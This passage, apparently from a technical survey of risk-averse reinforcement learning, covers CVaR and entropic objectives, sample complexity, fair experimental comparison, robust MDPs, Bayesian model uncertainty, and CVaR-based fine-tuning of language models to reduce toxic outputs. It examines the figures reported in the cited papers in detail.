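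For expectiles, the critic moves its estimate towards each new outcome, but gives more weight to outcomes below the estimate than to those above it. At τ = 0.1, an outcome below the estimate counts nine times as much as one the same distance above it. For CVaR, the critic keeps two estimates for each state and action. A fast one tracks the quantile q, and a slow one moves towards q − (q − x)₊/α, where x is the latest reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This target is again Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with q as the threshold.

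Both versions learned the safe path in a maze and on a grid with a cliff. On the lunar lander, the expectile version had a better CVaR of total return than a risk-neutral baseline, while the CVaR version was slightly worse than the baseline. The CVaR version was also harder to tune. In the lander and pendulum tasks, Luo and Delage used α = 0.9, the mildest of the three levels they tried, and found that very low values of α made performance worse. They attribute this to strong risk aversion discouraging exploration while the critic's estimates are still poor. Mild levels also make sense for a nested measure because the risk aversion compounds over hundreds of steps.

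### How much data does risk aversion need?

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* considers an agent that can ask a simulator for a sample next state from any state and action. For nested CVaR with S states and A actions, the best guarantee it reports for finding a policy within ε of the best needs a number of samples proportional to

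SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴α²),

apart from logarithmic factors. It also derives a lower bound that grows as 1/α², which would make this dependence on α unavoidable. An earlier lower bound grows only as 1/α.

A simple calculation suggests that 1/α² overstates the data needed when α is small. Suppose a bad outcome has a probability close to α. After n samples, the agent's estimate of that probability is typically off by about √(α/n). CVaR divides this error by α, so it becomes proportional to 1/√(αn). To keep it constant, n must grow as 1/α. A nested measure accumulates errors over many steps, but discounting limits the total to 1/(1 − γ) times the one-step error, whatever α is. By this reasoning, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 requires about ten times as much data, rather than a hundred.

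Entropic risk can require far more data, because the amount needed grows exponentially with β/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the known guarantee for estimating values requires about 3 times as much data as it does with β near 0 when γ = 0.9, and nearly 5 million times as much when γ = 0.99.

Very rare outcomes can affect the entropic risk measure. Suppose that a run normally returns 100, but returns 0 with a probability of one in 22,000. With β = 0.1, that possibility lowers the measure from 100 to about 93. An agent would need tens of thousands of runs to discover the bad outcome.

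In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Fei, Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that learn without a simulator in episodes of H steps. They measured regret, the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best one during learning. Any algorithm whose regret grows no faster than about the square root of the number of steps must still have regret that grows exponentially with the size of β and with H.

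No finite amount of data can guarantee a good policy under the worst-case measure. A road with no crashes and a road with one crash per billion runs have very different worst cases, but an agent is unlikely to tell them apart in a million runs. However many runs the agent makes, crashes could be so rare that it would probably never see one.

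## How do risk-averse and expected-return policies compare in tests?

Comparing a risk-averse policy with an expected-return policy requires measuring the worst returns, which are as rare in testing as in training. Many published experiments are too small or too uneven to do this well. In the better experiments, risk-averse policies have lower mean returns but less severe bad outcomes, and how much mean return they give up for this varies widely between tasks.

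### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test reports both the mean return and a tail measure for every policy. Cautious policies look like failures when only the mean is reported, but the tail measure isn't enough by itself because a policy that does nothing can score well on it.

Estimating CVaR takes far more test episodes than estimating the mean, because an estimate of CVaR at 1% from 1,000 episodes uses only the worst ten. Suppose the short route has a crash rate of one in a thousand. Its true CVaR at 1% is 4, so the long route, at 6, is better by this measure. But there is a 37% chance that 1,000 test runs include no crash, in which case the estimate for the short route is 10 and the test favours the wrong route. The estimate is 4 with one crash, −2 with two and −8 with three.

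Sample estimates of CVaR are also too high on average. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR is a maximum over thresholds, and a sample estimate uses the threshold that gives the highest value on that sample. For the original short route, with a crash rate of 5%, the estimate of CVaR at 5% from 1,000 runs averages about −47, while the true value is −50.

Variation between episodes differs from variation between training runs. One algorithm might produce a perfect policy in nine training runs out of ten and a policy that always crashes in the tenth, while another always produces a policy that crashes in a tenth of its episodes. If a researcher pools all the episodes, the two algorithms have identical return distributions. An operator who can test a policy before using it would much prefer the first algorithm, because the one bad policy is easy to spot and discard. A researcher who does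 only a few training runs can miss such failures. If training fails a fifth of the time, there is a 33% chance that five runs will include no failures.

Both methods also need the same amount of tuning for a fair comparison. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings of a new method and reports the best score, luck alone raises that score by nearly two standard deviations on average.

### A limit on what risk aversion can win

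No policy can have a higher mean return than the policy that maximises the mean. If a risk-averse agent beats an expected-return agent on both mean and tail, then the expected-return agent had not found its best policy, the two agents were trained or tested under different conditions, or the result is noise. Similarly, no policy can have a better CVaR than the policy that optimises CVaR. In the driving game described earlier, the standard CVaR gradient method produced a policy with a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral agent's, so it had clearly failed to optimise its objective.

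Shahrooei and Baheri (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, report that their risk-averse agent did better on both counts. They modified SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns the expected return of each action step by step. Their agent scores an action by Q(s, a) − βU(s, a), where Q is the estimated return and U is large when that estimate is far from its latest target. With β = 0.5, an action with a Q of 0.4 and a U of 0.62 scores 0.09, so the agent prefers an action with a Q of 0.3 and a U of 0.37, which scores 0.115.

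One of their tasks is a grid with a cliff. Each move costs 1, the goal earns 101 and a fall costs 49. Over the last 20 episodes of 50 training runs, the averages in the easier version were:

| Agent | Mean return | Standard deviation | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 72.48 | 36.1 | 72.74 |
| Q-learning | 74.59 | 28.52 | 61.46 |
| Risk-averse SARSA | 87.99 | 10.65 | 21.74 |

(The paper's text puts the reduction in failures at 35% and 30%, but these figures imply 70% against SARSA and 65% against Q-learning.)

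The danger in this grid comes from traps that always push the agent down towards the cliff. An agent that knows where they are can avoid them on every run, so the policy with the highest mean return should also be safe, with no spread in its returns. The two baselines either had not finished learning or were still making random exploratory moves. The result is therefore evidence that U guides exploration well, which is how Shahrooei and Baheri explain it, but it provides little evidence about how much mean return a risk-averse objective gives up.

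Shahrooei and Baheri's third task, in which a rover cannot see obstacles directly, looks more like a real trade-off between mean return and risk. In the harder version on the small map, the risk-averse agent had a lower mean return than the baseline (−264.00 against −247.70), but also a smaller standard deviation (89.72 against 102.58) and about 1% fewer collisions. On a larger map, it had a slightly lower mean, a larger spread and the same number of collisions. They report no tail measure for any of the tasks.

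### Caution that goes too far

Two older experiments show how a risk-averse objective can cost too much. The first is Gaskett's test, mentioned earlier, of Heger's worst-case algorithm on a cliff with random movements. The algorithm updates its estimate for an action to

min( old estimate, r + γ × best estimate in the next state ).

The estimate can only decrease, so a single slip lowers it permanently. If the agent can slip anywhere, every route eventually looks as bad as a fall, and the agent has no reason to head for the goal.

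Gaskett tried a compromise that values the next state at (1 − β) times the value of its best action plus β times the value of its worst. If the best action at the edge of a cliff is worth 10 and the worst is worth −50, the state is worth −20 when β = 0.5. According to García and Fernández, this agent was as pessimistic as Heger's at β = 0.5, but it sometimes reached the goal, which Heger's did not.

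In the second experiment, from *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) trained agents to divide money between a liquid asset and a non-liquid one that might default. One agent maximised expected return, another did so with a limit on variance, and a third maximised the Sharpe ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation. García and Fernández report that the expected-return policy was risky and gained more than the variance-limited one. The Sharpe policy almost never bought the non-liquid asset, and Tamar and colleagues suggested that other risk measures might be more prudent.

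Maximising the ratio of mean profit to its standard deviation can put very little money in the asset with the higher mean. Suppose the liquid asset has a mean profit of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the non-liquid asset has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are independent, the ratio is highest with about 2% of the money in the non-liquid asset. The algorithms in the 2012 study guarantee only a local optimum, so the experiment compared the policies that training found, which may not be the best possible.

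### Exponential utility on real share prices

Jonnalagadda and colleagues also tested investment agents that maximise a nested entropic measure at several values of β. The agents could buy or short ten large American shares and a proxy for the rest of the market. They trained on prices from 2013 to 2019 and were tested on prices from 2021 to 2023. The drawdown below is the largest fall from a peak, calculated without compounding, so it can exceed 100% for an agent that invests borrowed money.

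| Agent | Total return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | +46% | 24.9% |
| Entropic, β = 0.05 | +24% | 13.4% |
| Entropic, β = 0.01 | +22% | 23.1% |
| Expected return, β = 0 | −90% | 129.8% |
| CVaR baseline | +47% | 19.1% |

The risk-averse agents did far better on these figures, but the logical limit applies again. The expected-return agent lost 90% because it took positions worth 8.8 times its capital, which had suited the training years. Its daily reward was the logarithm of the portfolio's growth, so its return was the logarithm of its final wealth. An agent that maximises the average of that return is already averse to losing money. Its loss therefore looks like a failure to learn a policy that works in new conditions, and the risk penalty helped the other agents by limiting their borrowing.

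Three years of prices are also a single run. That is enough to measure a drawdown, which describes the path within a run, but not to estimate the worst 5% of runs. The choice of β was fragile too. Jonnalagadda and colleagues chose β = 0.01 from its 2020 results, but in the test β = 0.05 earned slightly more with little more than half the drawdown.

The study's Sharpe ratios are inconsistent with its returns. The agent with β = 0.1 has a total return of +46% but a test Sharpe ratio of −0.86, measured against a risk-free rate of zero. A portfolio that grows must have a positive average daily return, so its ratio must be positive. The two figures may come from different training runs.

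To compare the methods under equal conditions, Jonnalagadda and colleagues gave them all the same simple linear features and made them learn only from data collected by their current policy. This put some baselines at a disadvantage, because they were designed to use neural networks and reuse old data. The CVaR baseline still did better than the selected entropic agent on return, drawdown and Sharpe ratio.

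Smaller tests in the same study, with five training runs each, gave mixed results. In a simulated electricity network, the agent with β = 0.01 had, as expected, a lower mean total reward than the agent with β = 0 (−182.46 compared with −169.55) and a smaller standard deviation of rewards (1.00 compared with 1.12). On a grid with a cliff, the risk-averse agent kept further from the edge and took 17 steps on average instead of 15.45. But movement on that grid is deterministic, so a fully trained agent could walk along the edge safely. In a diabetes simulator, the risk-neutral agent drove a patient's blood sugar to fatal levels, while the risk-averse agent kept it stable. Since the reward heavily penalised low blood sugar, the risk-neutral agent cannot have been close to maximising its expected return.

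### A clean exchange, and some that are not

*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Urpí, Curi and Krause, 2021) measures the trade-off between risk-averse and expected-return policies using a simulated car that starts at rest and must reach a goal quickly. The car loses 10 points per step and earns 370 for reaching the goal. Each step above the speed limit also carries a 0.2 probability of a 25-point penalty, or 5 points on average.

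The expected-return agent accelerated as hard as it could. It arrived in 24 steps, 13 of them above the speed limit, with a mean return of 79.8 and a CVaR at 10% of 15.6. The agent trained for CVaR never exceeded the limit and took 33 steps. Its mean and CVaR were both 48.0, because nothing random can happen to a car that never speeds. The standard deviation of 8.3 reported with that figure must therefore come from differences between training runs. Each agent did better on the measure it was trained for, and the risk-averse agent's mean return was 31.8 lower while its CVaR was 32.4 higher.

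A third agent was meant to maximise CVaR but sped like the first. It assumed that returns follow a normal distribution, and Urpí and colleagues say that this led it to underestimate the variance. However, the error probably came from the agent's learned estimate of the variance rather than from the assumption of a normal distribution. Thirteen independent chances of a fine have a standard deviation of about 36 points, and a normal distribution with that standard deviation and the same mean has a CVaR of about 16.5, which is close to the true value and far below 48.

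Urpí and colleagues then studied offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself. Their algorithm was the first for risk-averse offline learning, and *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) still listed only a few others. They tested it on three simulated walking and running robots, with random penalties for going too fast or leaning too far. The "medium" recordings came from a mediocre policy and the "expert" recordings from a good one.

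With the medium recordings, the risk-averse agent had a lower mean than the best expected-return agent but much better tail performance. With the expert recordings, it had both a higher mean and better tail performance, so the expected-return agents had evidently not found the best policies. The medium results also suggest this, since on one robot imitating the recordings gave a mean of 354, while the better of the two expected-return agents reached 341.

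Urpí and colleagues suggest two reasons why the risk-averse agents did better on both measures. The risk-averse robots stayed upright for longer and so collected more reward, and a pessimistic objective discourages an agent from trusting its estimates where it has little data. A better expected-return algorithm might also provide these benefits. Training for a particular risk level did not always give the best result at that level. On the running robot, an agent trained for CVaR at 25% had a better CVaR at 10% than the agent trained for 10%, with both sets of recordings.

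### Benchmarks that count safety costs

Safety benchmarks give the agent a reward for its task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. In Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, each collision, entry into a hazard or press of a wrong button adds 1 to the cost. A risk-averse agent in this setting maximises expected reward while keeping the CVaR of the cost, here the mean cost of the worst runs, below a limit.

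*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) compared three agents over ten training runs each. The first limits the mean cost and the second limits CVaR. The third, which the paper introduces, also limits CVaR but explores optimistically. Where its estimates disagree, it assumes a high reward and a low cost, which leads it to explore there.

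In one version of the Guarded Maze, the guard imposes a cost. The short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is there, the long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the ordinary CVaR agent learned the long path in six of ten training runs and the optimistic CVaR agent in all ten. With a guard in 10% of episodes, the ordinary agent learned it in three runs and the optimistic agent in eight. If the two methods were equally reliable, chance would favour the optimistic one by at least this much about 4% of the time in each setting. In its failed runs, the ordinary agent could take neither path, which would look like a good result if only cost were measured.

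In Safety-Gymnasium, McCarthy and colleagues set a cost limit of 10 and tested each trained agent for 100 episodes. On the easier task, the mean-cost agent earned a reward of 35.1, with a mean cost of 15.5 and an average cost of 31.0 in its worst quarter of runs. The optimistic agent earned 32.8, with a mean cost of 3.9 and a worst-quarter cost of 10.0. Its reward was 7% lower, but its worst-quarter cost was two-thirds lower, which seems a good trade.

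The mean-cost agent exceeded its cost limit by more than half, so it was not a properly trained risk-neutral baseline. The optimistic agent also reduced the mean cost by three-quarters, more than it reduced the tail. Lowering the limit on the mean cost to about 4 might have had much the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

In another test, CityLearn, an agent must keep a building comfortable for a month while drawing little electricity from the grid, with random power cuts. The optimistic agent reduced the mean cost by 143 and CVaR at 5% by 158, so most of the improvement was again a shift of the whole distribution. It did prepare better for power cuts, as the share of outage time with the wrong indoor temperature fell from 0.73 to 0.65. However, the reward fell sharply, from −606 to −1,299.

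### Mean given up and tail gained

The next table compares each risk-averse agent with the expected-return agent that had the highest mean on the same task. If the mean given up is negative, the risk-averse agent had the higher mean. The last column gives the weight w at which the two agents tie on (1 − w) × mean + w × CVaR. An operator who puts more weight than this on CVaR should prefer the risk-averse agent. The column is empty for the safety benchmarks because they measure reward and cost in different units.

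| Test | Tail measure | Mean given up | Tail gained | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-route example | CVaR at 10% | 1 | 26 | 0.04 |
| Car | CVaR at 10% | 31.8 | 32.4 | 0.50 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | CVaR at 10% | 10 | 148 | 0.06 |
| Walker, medium | CVaR at 10% | 36 | 234 | 0.13 |
| Hopper, medium | CVaR at 10% | 93 | 164 | 0.36 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | CVaR at 10% | −170 | 39 | 0 |
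| Walker, expert | CVaR at 10% | −136 | 399 | 0 |
| Hopper, expert | CVaR at 10% | −205 | 128 | 0 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, goal task | cost in worst 25% | 2.3 | 21.0 | |
| Safety-Gymnasium, button task | cost in worst 25% | 3.4 | 23.4 | |
| CityLearn | cost in worst 5% | 693 | 158 | |

Some of these gaps are within the noise. For example, the gain of 39 for Half-Cheetah with expert recordings is the difference between scores of 595 and 556, which have standard deviations of 191 and 263. The car is the only experimental row where there is good reason to think both agents came close to their own best policies, and it has the highest break-even weight. When the expected-return agent is badly trained, the comparison understates how much expected return a risk-averse policy gives up.

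None of the tail measures covers a smaller share than the worst 5% of runs, so a robot that fails catastrophically once in ten thousand episodes could still have an excellent score in every row.

### Succeeding every time

Language-model agents usually work on tasks that they either complete or fail, such as changing a booking or fixing a bug. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the success rate determines the whole return distribution of an attempt, so no sensible risk measure can rank the agent with the lower rate higher. Risk aversion affects the comparison only when agents are judged on several attempts together.

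One measure, often written pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals pᵏ. An agent with a 90% success rate per attempt succeeds eight times in a row 43% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it needs a success rate of 98.7% per attempt.

Two agents that each complete 90% of attempts can score differently. When all eight attempts at a task must succeed (k = 8), an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth scores 90%. The measure rewards predictability, which is valuable if the operator can learn which tasks to withhold but does not reduce the number of failures.

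Estimating the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed takes many attempts per task. The unbiased estimate from n attempts is the fraction of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With k = 8, ten successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 100%, but nine successes give 20%, because only 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight exclude the failure. A single failure can therefore lower a task's estimate by 80 percentage points, so a benchmark needs many tasks or many more attempts per task for a stable average.

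The idea behind pass^k also works for returns of any size, because all k attempts succeed exactly when the worst one does. On the short route, the chance of eight runs without a crash is 66%, so the worst return in eight runs averages 0.66 × 10 − 0.34 × 50, or about −10, compared with 6 for the long route. Pass^k records only success or failure, so a run in which the agent gives up counts the same as one in which it deletes a customer's records.

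## Does risk aversion protect against a wrong model?

Most of the experiments above tested each policy in the environment where it was trained. The share-price experiment was an exception, and its risk-averse agents coped better with changed conditions than its expected-return agent did. Theory gives some reason to expect this, because a risk-averse agent that treats its model as correct often makes the same choices as an expected-return agent that allows for errors in its model. But this equivalence holds only for certain errors, which may not include the ones an operator is worried about.

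### An adversary with a budget

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities P with a collection of candidates, called the uncertainty set. The agent chooses a policy, an imaginary adversary chooses the candidate that is worst for that policy, and the agent maximises its expected return against this adversary:

max over policies π of min over P in the set of E[R | π, P].

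In its dual representation, CVaR at level α is the lowest expected return that an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if it can multiply each probability by at most 1/α. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 therefore maximises its worst-case expected return when any outcome could be up to ten times as likely as its model implies.

Under the entropic measure, the adversary has no fixed cap but pays for each distortion:

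Ent_β(R) = min over q of { E_q[R] + (1/β) Σ q log(q/p) }.

Here p is the model's distribution, q is the adversary's, and the sum is the relative entropy between them. On the short route with β = 0.01, the adversary's best choice is to raise the crash probability from 5% to 8.75%. This lowers the mean from 7 to 4.75, and adding the penalty of 1.22 gives 5.97, as before. A larger β reduces the penalty for the same distortion, so at β = 0.1 the adversary raises the crash probability to 96%.

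### One budget, or a new one at every step

In a run with many steps, how much the adversary can distort the model depends on whether the measure is static or nested. Chow and colleagues showed that under static CVaR the adversary may distort every transition, but the distortions along any path must multiply to at most 1/α over the whole run.

Under nested CVaR, the adversary's budget renews at each step, which is why static and nested CVaR give different values for the icy road at α = 0.1. The static adversary uses its whole budget to make ice certain, which gives −20. The nested adversary can also make a crash on ice certain, which gives −50.

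Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved in 2012 that maximising nested CVaR over a finite number of steps is equivalent to solving a robust problem with this renewed cap. The two problems have the same best action in every state. Osogami proved a similar result for entropic risk without discounting, where the static and nested versions coincide and the adversary's charges add up over the run. (The paper multiplies the relative entropy by the risk parameter where it should divide by it.)

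| Measure | What the adversary may do |
|---|---|
| Static CVaR | multiply the probability of any whole run by at most 1/α |
| Nested CVaR | multiply any transition probability by at most 1/α, at every step |
| Static EVaR | use a total expected relative entropy of log(1/α) over the run |
| Nested EVaR | use a relative entropy of log(1/α) at every step |
| Entropic risk, no discounting | make any distortion of possible events, at a price of 1/β per unit of relative entropy |

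*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) derives the static and nested forms of CVaR and EVaR for a fixed policy. The nested forms give a rectangular uncertainty set, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, so a one-step equation works. The static forms link the choices in different states, and the adversary generally needs to remember the run's history.

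Because of that memory, the static adversary is an odd way to represent model error. Over two trips on the short route at α = 0.1, the adversary gives the first trip a crash probability of 50%. If the first trip ends in a crash, the budget is used up and the second trip keeps its original 5%. If the first trip is safe, the adversary raises the second trip's crash probability to 95%. A real road with an underestimated crash rate would be dangerous on both trips, whatever happened on the first.

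A given CVaR level covers a smaller error in the crash rate as the run gets longer. Over 100 independent trips, the short route produces five crashes on average, and about 9.1 in the worst tenth of runs. The static CVaR at 10% therefore equals the mean return under a crash rate of about 9.1%, which is less than double the modelled rate. On a single trip, the same level covered a tenfold error. If the true rate is 20%, even the average run of 100 trips will be far worse than the CVaR calculated from the model. Good and bad luck largely cancel over that many trips, but a wrong crash rate affects all of them.

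Nested CVaR still accounts for a possible 50% crash rate on every trip, but it leads to the extreme caution described earlier. Its value also depends on when information arrives. If the driver learns whether the road was icy only after the trip, the nested CVaR of that trip is −20 instead of −50, although the return distribution is the same.

Neither version accounts for how much the agent knows. The cap of 1/α is the same after twenty observations as after twenty million, so an agent may be too cautious about a well-studied road and not cautious enough about a new one.

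### Events the model rules out

If the model gives the short route a crash probability of zero, multiplying that probability by any factor leaves it at zero. The short route then scores 10 at every level of risk aversion, even under the worst-case measure, as it did for the agent that had seen only crash-free runs. Godbout and Durand state that CVaR's reweighting affects only events with nonzero probability. The entropic adversary faces the same restriction, because giving a positive probability to an event that has zero probability under the model makes the relative entropy infinite.

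Risk aversion gives little protection when the model makes a bad outcome seem far less likely than it is. An agent that maximises CVaR at α = 0.05 takes the short route whenever the crash rate in its model is below one in 300, even if the true rate is 5%.

An engineer who writes the uncertainty set directly can avoid this problem. If the set contains every crash rate from 0 to 20%, the agent takes the long route even when the best estimate is zero. But the engineer must already have listed crashes as a possible outcome and given them a reward. This kind of robustness only covers uncertainty about the probabilities of known outcomes, so it offers no protection against a disaster that nobody listed, such as a flood that washes away the long route.

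### Aversion to ignorance

Instead of a set of candidate models, the agent can hold a probability distribution over models and be averse to its uncertainty about which is right. An agent can be averse to chance but indifferent to this uncertainty, as the earlier example of the road of unknown kind showed. The two kinds of aversion can also lead to opposite choices about which risk to take.

Suppose the short route's crash rate is known to be exactly 5%, and a new road has just opened. There are two equally likely models of the new road. It always returns 9 under one and always returns 3 under the other. The short route is the same under both models.

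An agent averse only to chance calculates the CVaR under each model and averages the results. At α = 0.5, the short route scores 4 and the new road scores (9 + 3)/2 = 6, so the agent takes the new road. An agent averse only to ignorance calculates the mean under each model and applies CVaR to those means. The short route scores 7 and the new road scores 3, its mean under the worse half of the models, so this agent takes the short route.

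The second attitude seems better suited to a policy that will run many times. Over a thousand trips, the short route's total will be close to 7,000, while the new road's will be either 9,000 or 3,000. For a single trip, the operator has more reason to fear the crash. (A single trial would also reveal which kind of road the new one is, a benefit that neither calculation includes.)

Benyamine and colleagues studied which risk measures allow a Bellman equation with one number per state when an agent is averse only to uncertainty about the true model. They considered measures that depend only on the distribution of the expected return and never fall when that distribution improves. If the true model is drawn once and then stays fixed, only the worst case and the best case qualify. If a new model is drawn independently at every step, the mean also qualifies. CVaR and entropic risk qualify in neither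 case, even when the uncertainty about each state is independent of the uncertainty about other states.

The mean can fail to satisfy the one-step equation when the model is fixed but unknown. One example amounts to a machine that pays 1 a day until it breaks. Its daily survival probability is fixed but unknown, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the machine's average value is 2 log 2, or about 1.386. The one-step equation uses the average survival probability of 0.5 and gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.386 = 1.347. The true value is higher because a machine that survives its first day is probably one of the reliable ones, which the equation doesn't take into account.

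This result helps explain why robust methods often plan for the worst case. With a fixed model, finding the policy with the best mean or the best VaR across models is NP-hard, while worst-case planning with a convex rectangular set takes polynomial time for a given discount factor. Benyamine and colleagues mention three ways to use other measures: adding information to the state, using nested measures, or improving the policy by gradient steps without a Bellman equation.

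### Is the worst case needlessly cautious?

Critics object that designers choose rectangular sets because they make the problem easy to solve, and that the resulting policies are more cautious than the evidence warrants. Suppose a route crosses ten junctions, each with an estimated accident probability of 1% that could be as high as 3%. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose 3% at every junction, so the agent plans for an average of 0.3 accidents per run instead of 0.1. If each junction independently has a 5% chance of being at 3%, the probability that all ten are at 3% is about one in ten trillion.

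One reply is to limit how many estimates can be wrong. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément describes, the adversary may depart from the best estimates at most K times. With K = 2, the agent plans for 2 × 0.03 + 8 × 0.01 = 0.14 accidents. To plan optimally, the agent must know how many departures have already occurred, so it must observe the actual accident probability at each junction. A real vehicle observes only whether it had an accident.

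Osogami responds by shrinking the set of probabilities the adversary can choose from. A nested measure that gives half its weight to the mean and half to CVaR at 10% corresponds to an adversary who can raise the short route's crash probability to 27.5% instead of 50%. The agent can still use a one-step equation. The adversary is weaker at each junction, but the measure still assumes that all ten junctions are bad together.

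That assumption is reasonable when the errors share a cause. If all ten estimates come from data collected in one dry summer, the first winter could make every junction more dangerous at once, and a limit of two departures would understate the risk. The objection is strong when the errors are independent, so an engineer needs to know where the estimates came from before choosing a set.

### A Bayesian method and its tests

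*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) combines both kinds of aversion. Its example is a policymaker who wants to help the poorest 5% of earners but doesn't know exactly how incomes are distributed. An inner risk measure averages income over the poorest 5% under each possible distribution. An outer measure then averages those results over, say, the worst half of the distributions.

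Their learning agent does the same with transition probabilities. It starts with a prior distribution over models, updates it by Bayes' rule after each stage of experience, and solves

V(s) = max over a of outer over P [ inner over s′ ( r + γV(s′) ) ].

This criterion is nested because it applies both measures at every step, so the impossibility result of Benyamine and colleagues does not cover it. As data accumulate, the distribution narrows around the true model and the outer measure stops mattering. Han and colleagues prove that the agent's values then come close to the best possible under the inner measure, if the agent keeps exploring and can reach every state from every other. The extra caution therefore shrinks as the agent learns, unlike under the fixed cap of 1/α.

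A prior can also prevent probability estimates of zero. The default prior in the experiments gives some weight to every listed next state. With two outcomes, it adds half a crash and half a safe run to the counts. After twenty safe runs on the short route, the estimated crash probability is therefore 0.5/21, or 2.4%. The mean return is then 8.6, so an expected-return agent still takes the short route. CVaR at 10% raises the crash probability to 24% and gives −4.3, so a risk-averse agent takes the long route.

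In an inventory task, aversion to chance and robustness had different effects on restocking. The risk-neutral agent restocked to 8 units when it had 2 or fewer left. The agent averse to chance, which used CVaR at 50% as the inner measure, restocked when it had 4 or fewer left, but still to 8. A robust agent, whose uncertainty set limited relative entropy, also restocked at 4 or fewer, but only to 7.

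Han and colleagues also tested a betting game in which agents see how many of ten coins landed heads and bet on whether the next count will be higher or lower. The agents trained with a heads probability of 0.6 and were then tested on values from 0.3 to 0.9. Using CVaR as the outer measure gave lower worst-case costs than averaging over models. The robust agents had an advantage only when the actual change matched the size assumed in their uncertainty sets, so the comparison depends partly on the set sizes chosen.

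The last test used real prices from two Chinese share indexes. For each index, the agents sold an option and traded the index monthly to limit their losses. The agent averse to ignorance lost 401 yuan on one index and 190 on the other, the agent that averaged over models lost 96 and 99, and a standard hedging formula lost 455 and 253. Aversion to ignorance made the result worse both times, but a precaution can be worthwhile even if it doesn't help in a particular year. The two tests covered almost the same twelve months in the same national market, so they are very weak evidence of how the agents would perform in a crisis.

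## What does risk-averse training do to language models?

A language model is also a policy. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A run starts with a prompt and ends with a finished answer, which usually earns the only reward. Developers get that reward in two ways. For conversation, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. For mathematics and code, a program checks the answer and returns 1 or 0. In both cases, the standard objective is the mean reward. Tuning with a reward model, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The return for answer y to prompt x is then

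G = r(x, y) − κ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π₀ is the model before tuning and κ sets the size of the penalty. Adding a token has no random effect on the text, so all the chance in a run comes from which prompt arrives and how the model samples its words.

### Learning from the lowest-scoring runs

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) brought CVaR into RLHF. Chaudhary and colleagues object to limits on average harmfulness because harmless answers can offset toxic ones. Their method starts with a model already tuned on positive examples. In each round of training, the model completes 128 prompts. Following Greenberg and colleagues' gradual schedule, it learns from all the completions at first and, near the end of training, only from the 40% with the lowest rewards, or 20% on one task.

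The tasks were to finish film reviews in a positive tone and to continue web comments and other web text without toxicity. The main model was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The baselines included the untuned model, supervised tuning and ordinary RLHF. In the table below, "tail" means the average reward on the prompts with the worst scores. Each row comes from a single training run per method.

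| Task and model | Mean, ordinary | Mean, risk-averse | Tail, ordinary | Tail, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1.01 | 1.24 | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 4.29 | 4.58 | 2.44 | 2.83 |

With three training runs per method, GPT-2's tail score on film reviews rose from −1.16 to −0.44, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51.

The risk-averse model has the higher mean in both rows, so ordinary RLHF did not find the policy with the highest mean reward. This may be because RLHF maximises reward minus the penalty for drifting from the original model, and a model that drifts further can score higher on reward alone. Other results from Chaudhary and colleagues fit this explanation. When they lowered α from 0.4 to 0.3 and 0.2 on film reviews, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.74 and 1.76. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts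 a fixed set of human-written text, rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and 48.6. Stronger risk aversion seems to have pushed the model harder towards reward, with some loss of fluency, rather than lowering the mean to improve the tail.

### One model with an adjustable risk level

Chaudhary and colleagues' method needs a new training run for every α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. The objective is the CVaR of G over the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts and over a range of α. For each prompt and α, a second network predicts the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

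They trained at levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested at levels in between, with 64 answers per prompt. The data were film reviews, toxic web text and prompts covering 19 categories of harm. The results below are for a model with 70 million parameters on the harm prompts, where higher scores mean less harmful answers.

| Model | Mean of worst 20% | Mean of worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −2.83 | −2.38 |
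| Untuned, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Chaudhary's method, trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Chaudhary's method, trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Chaudhary's method, trained at the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

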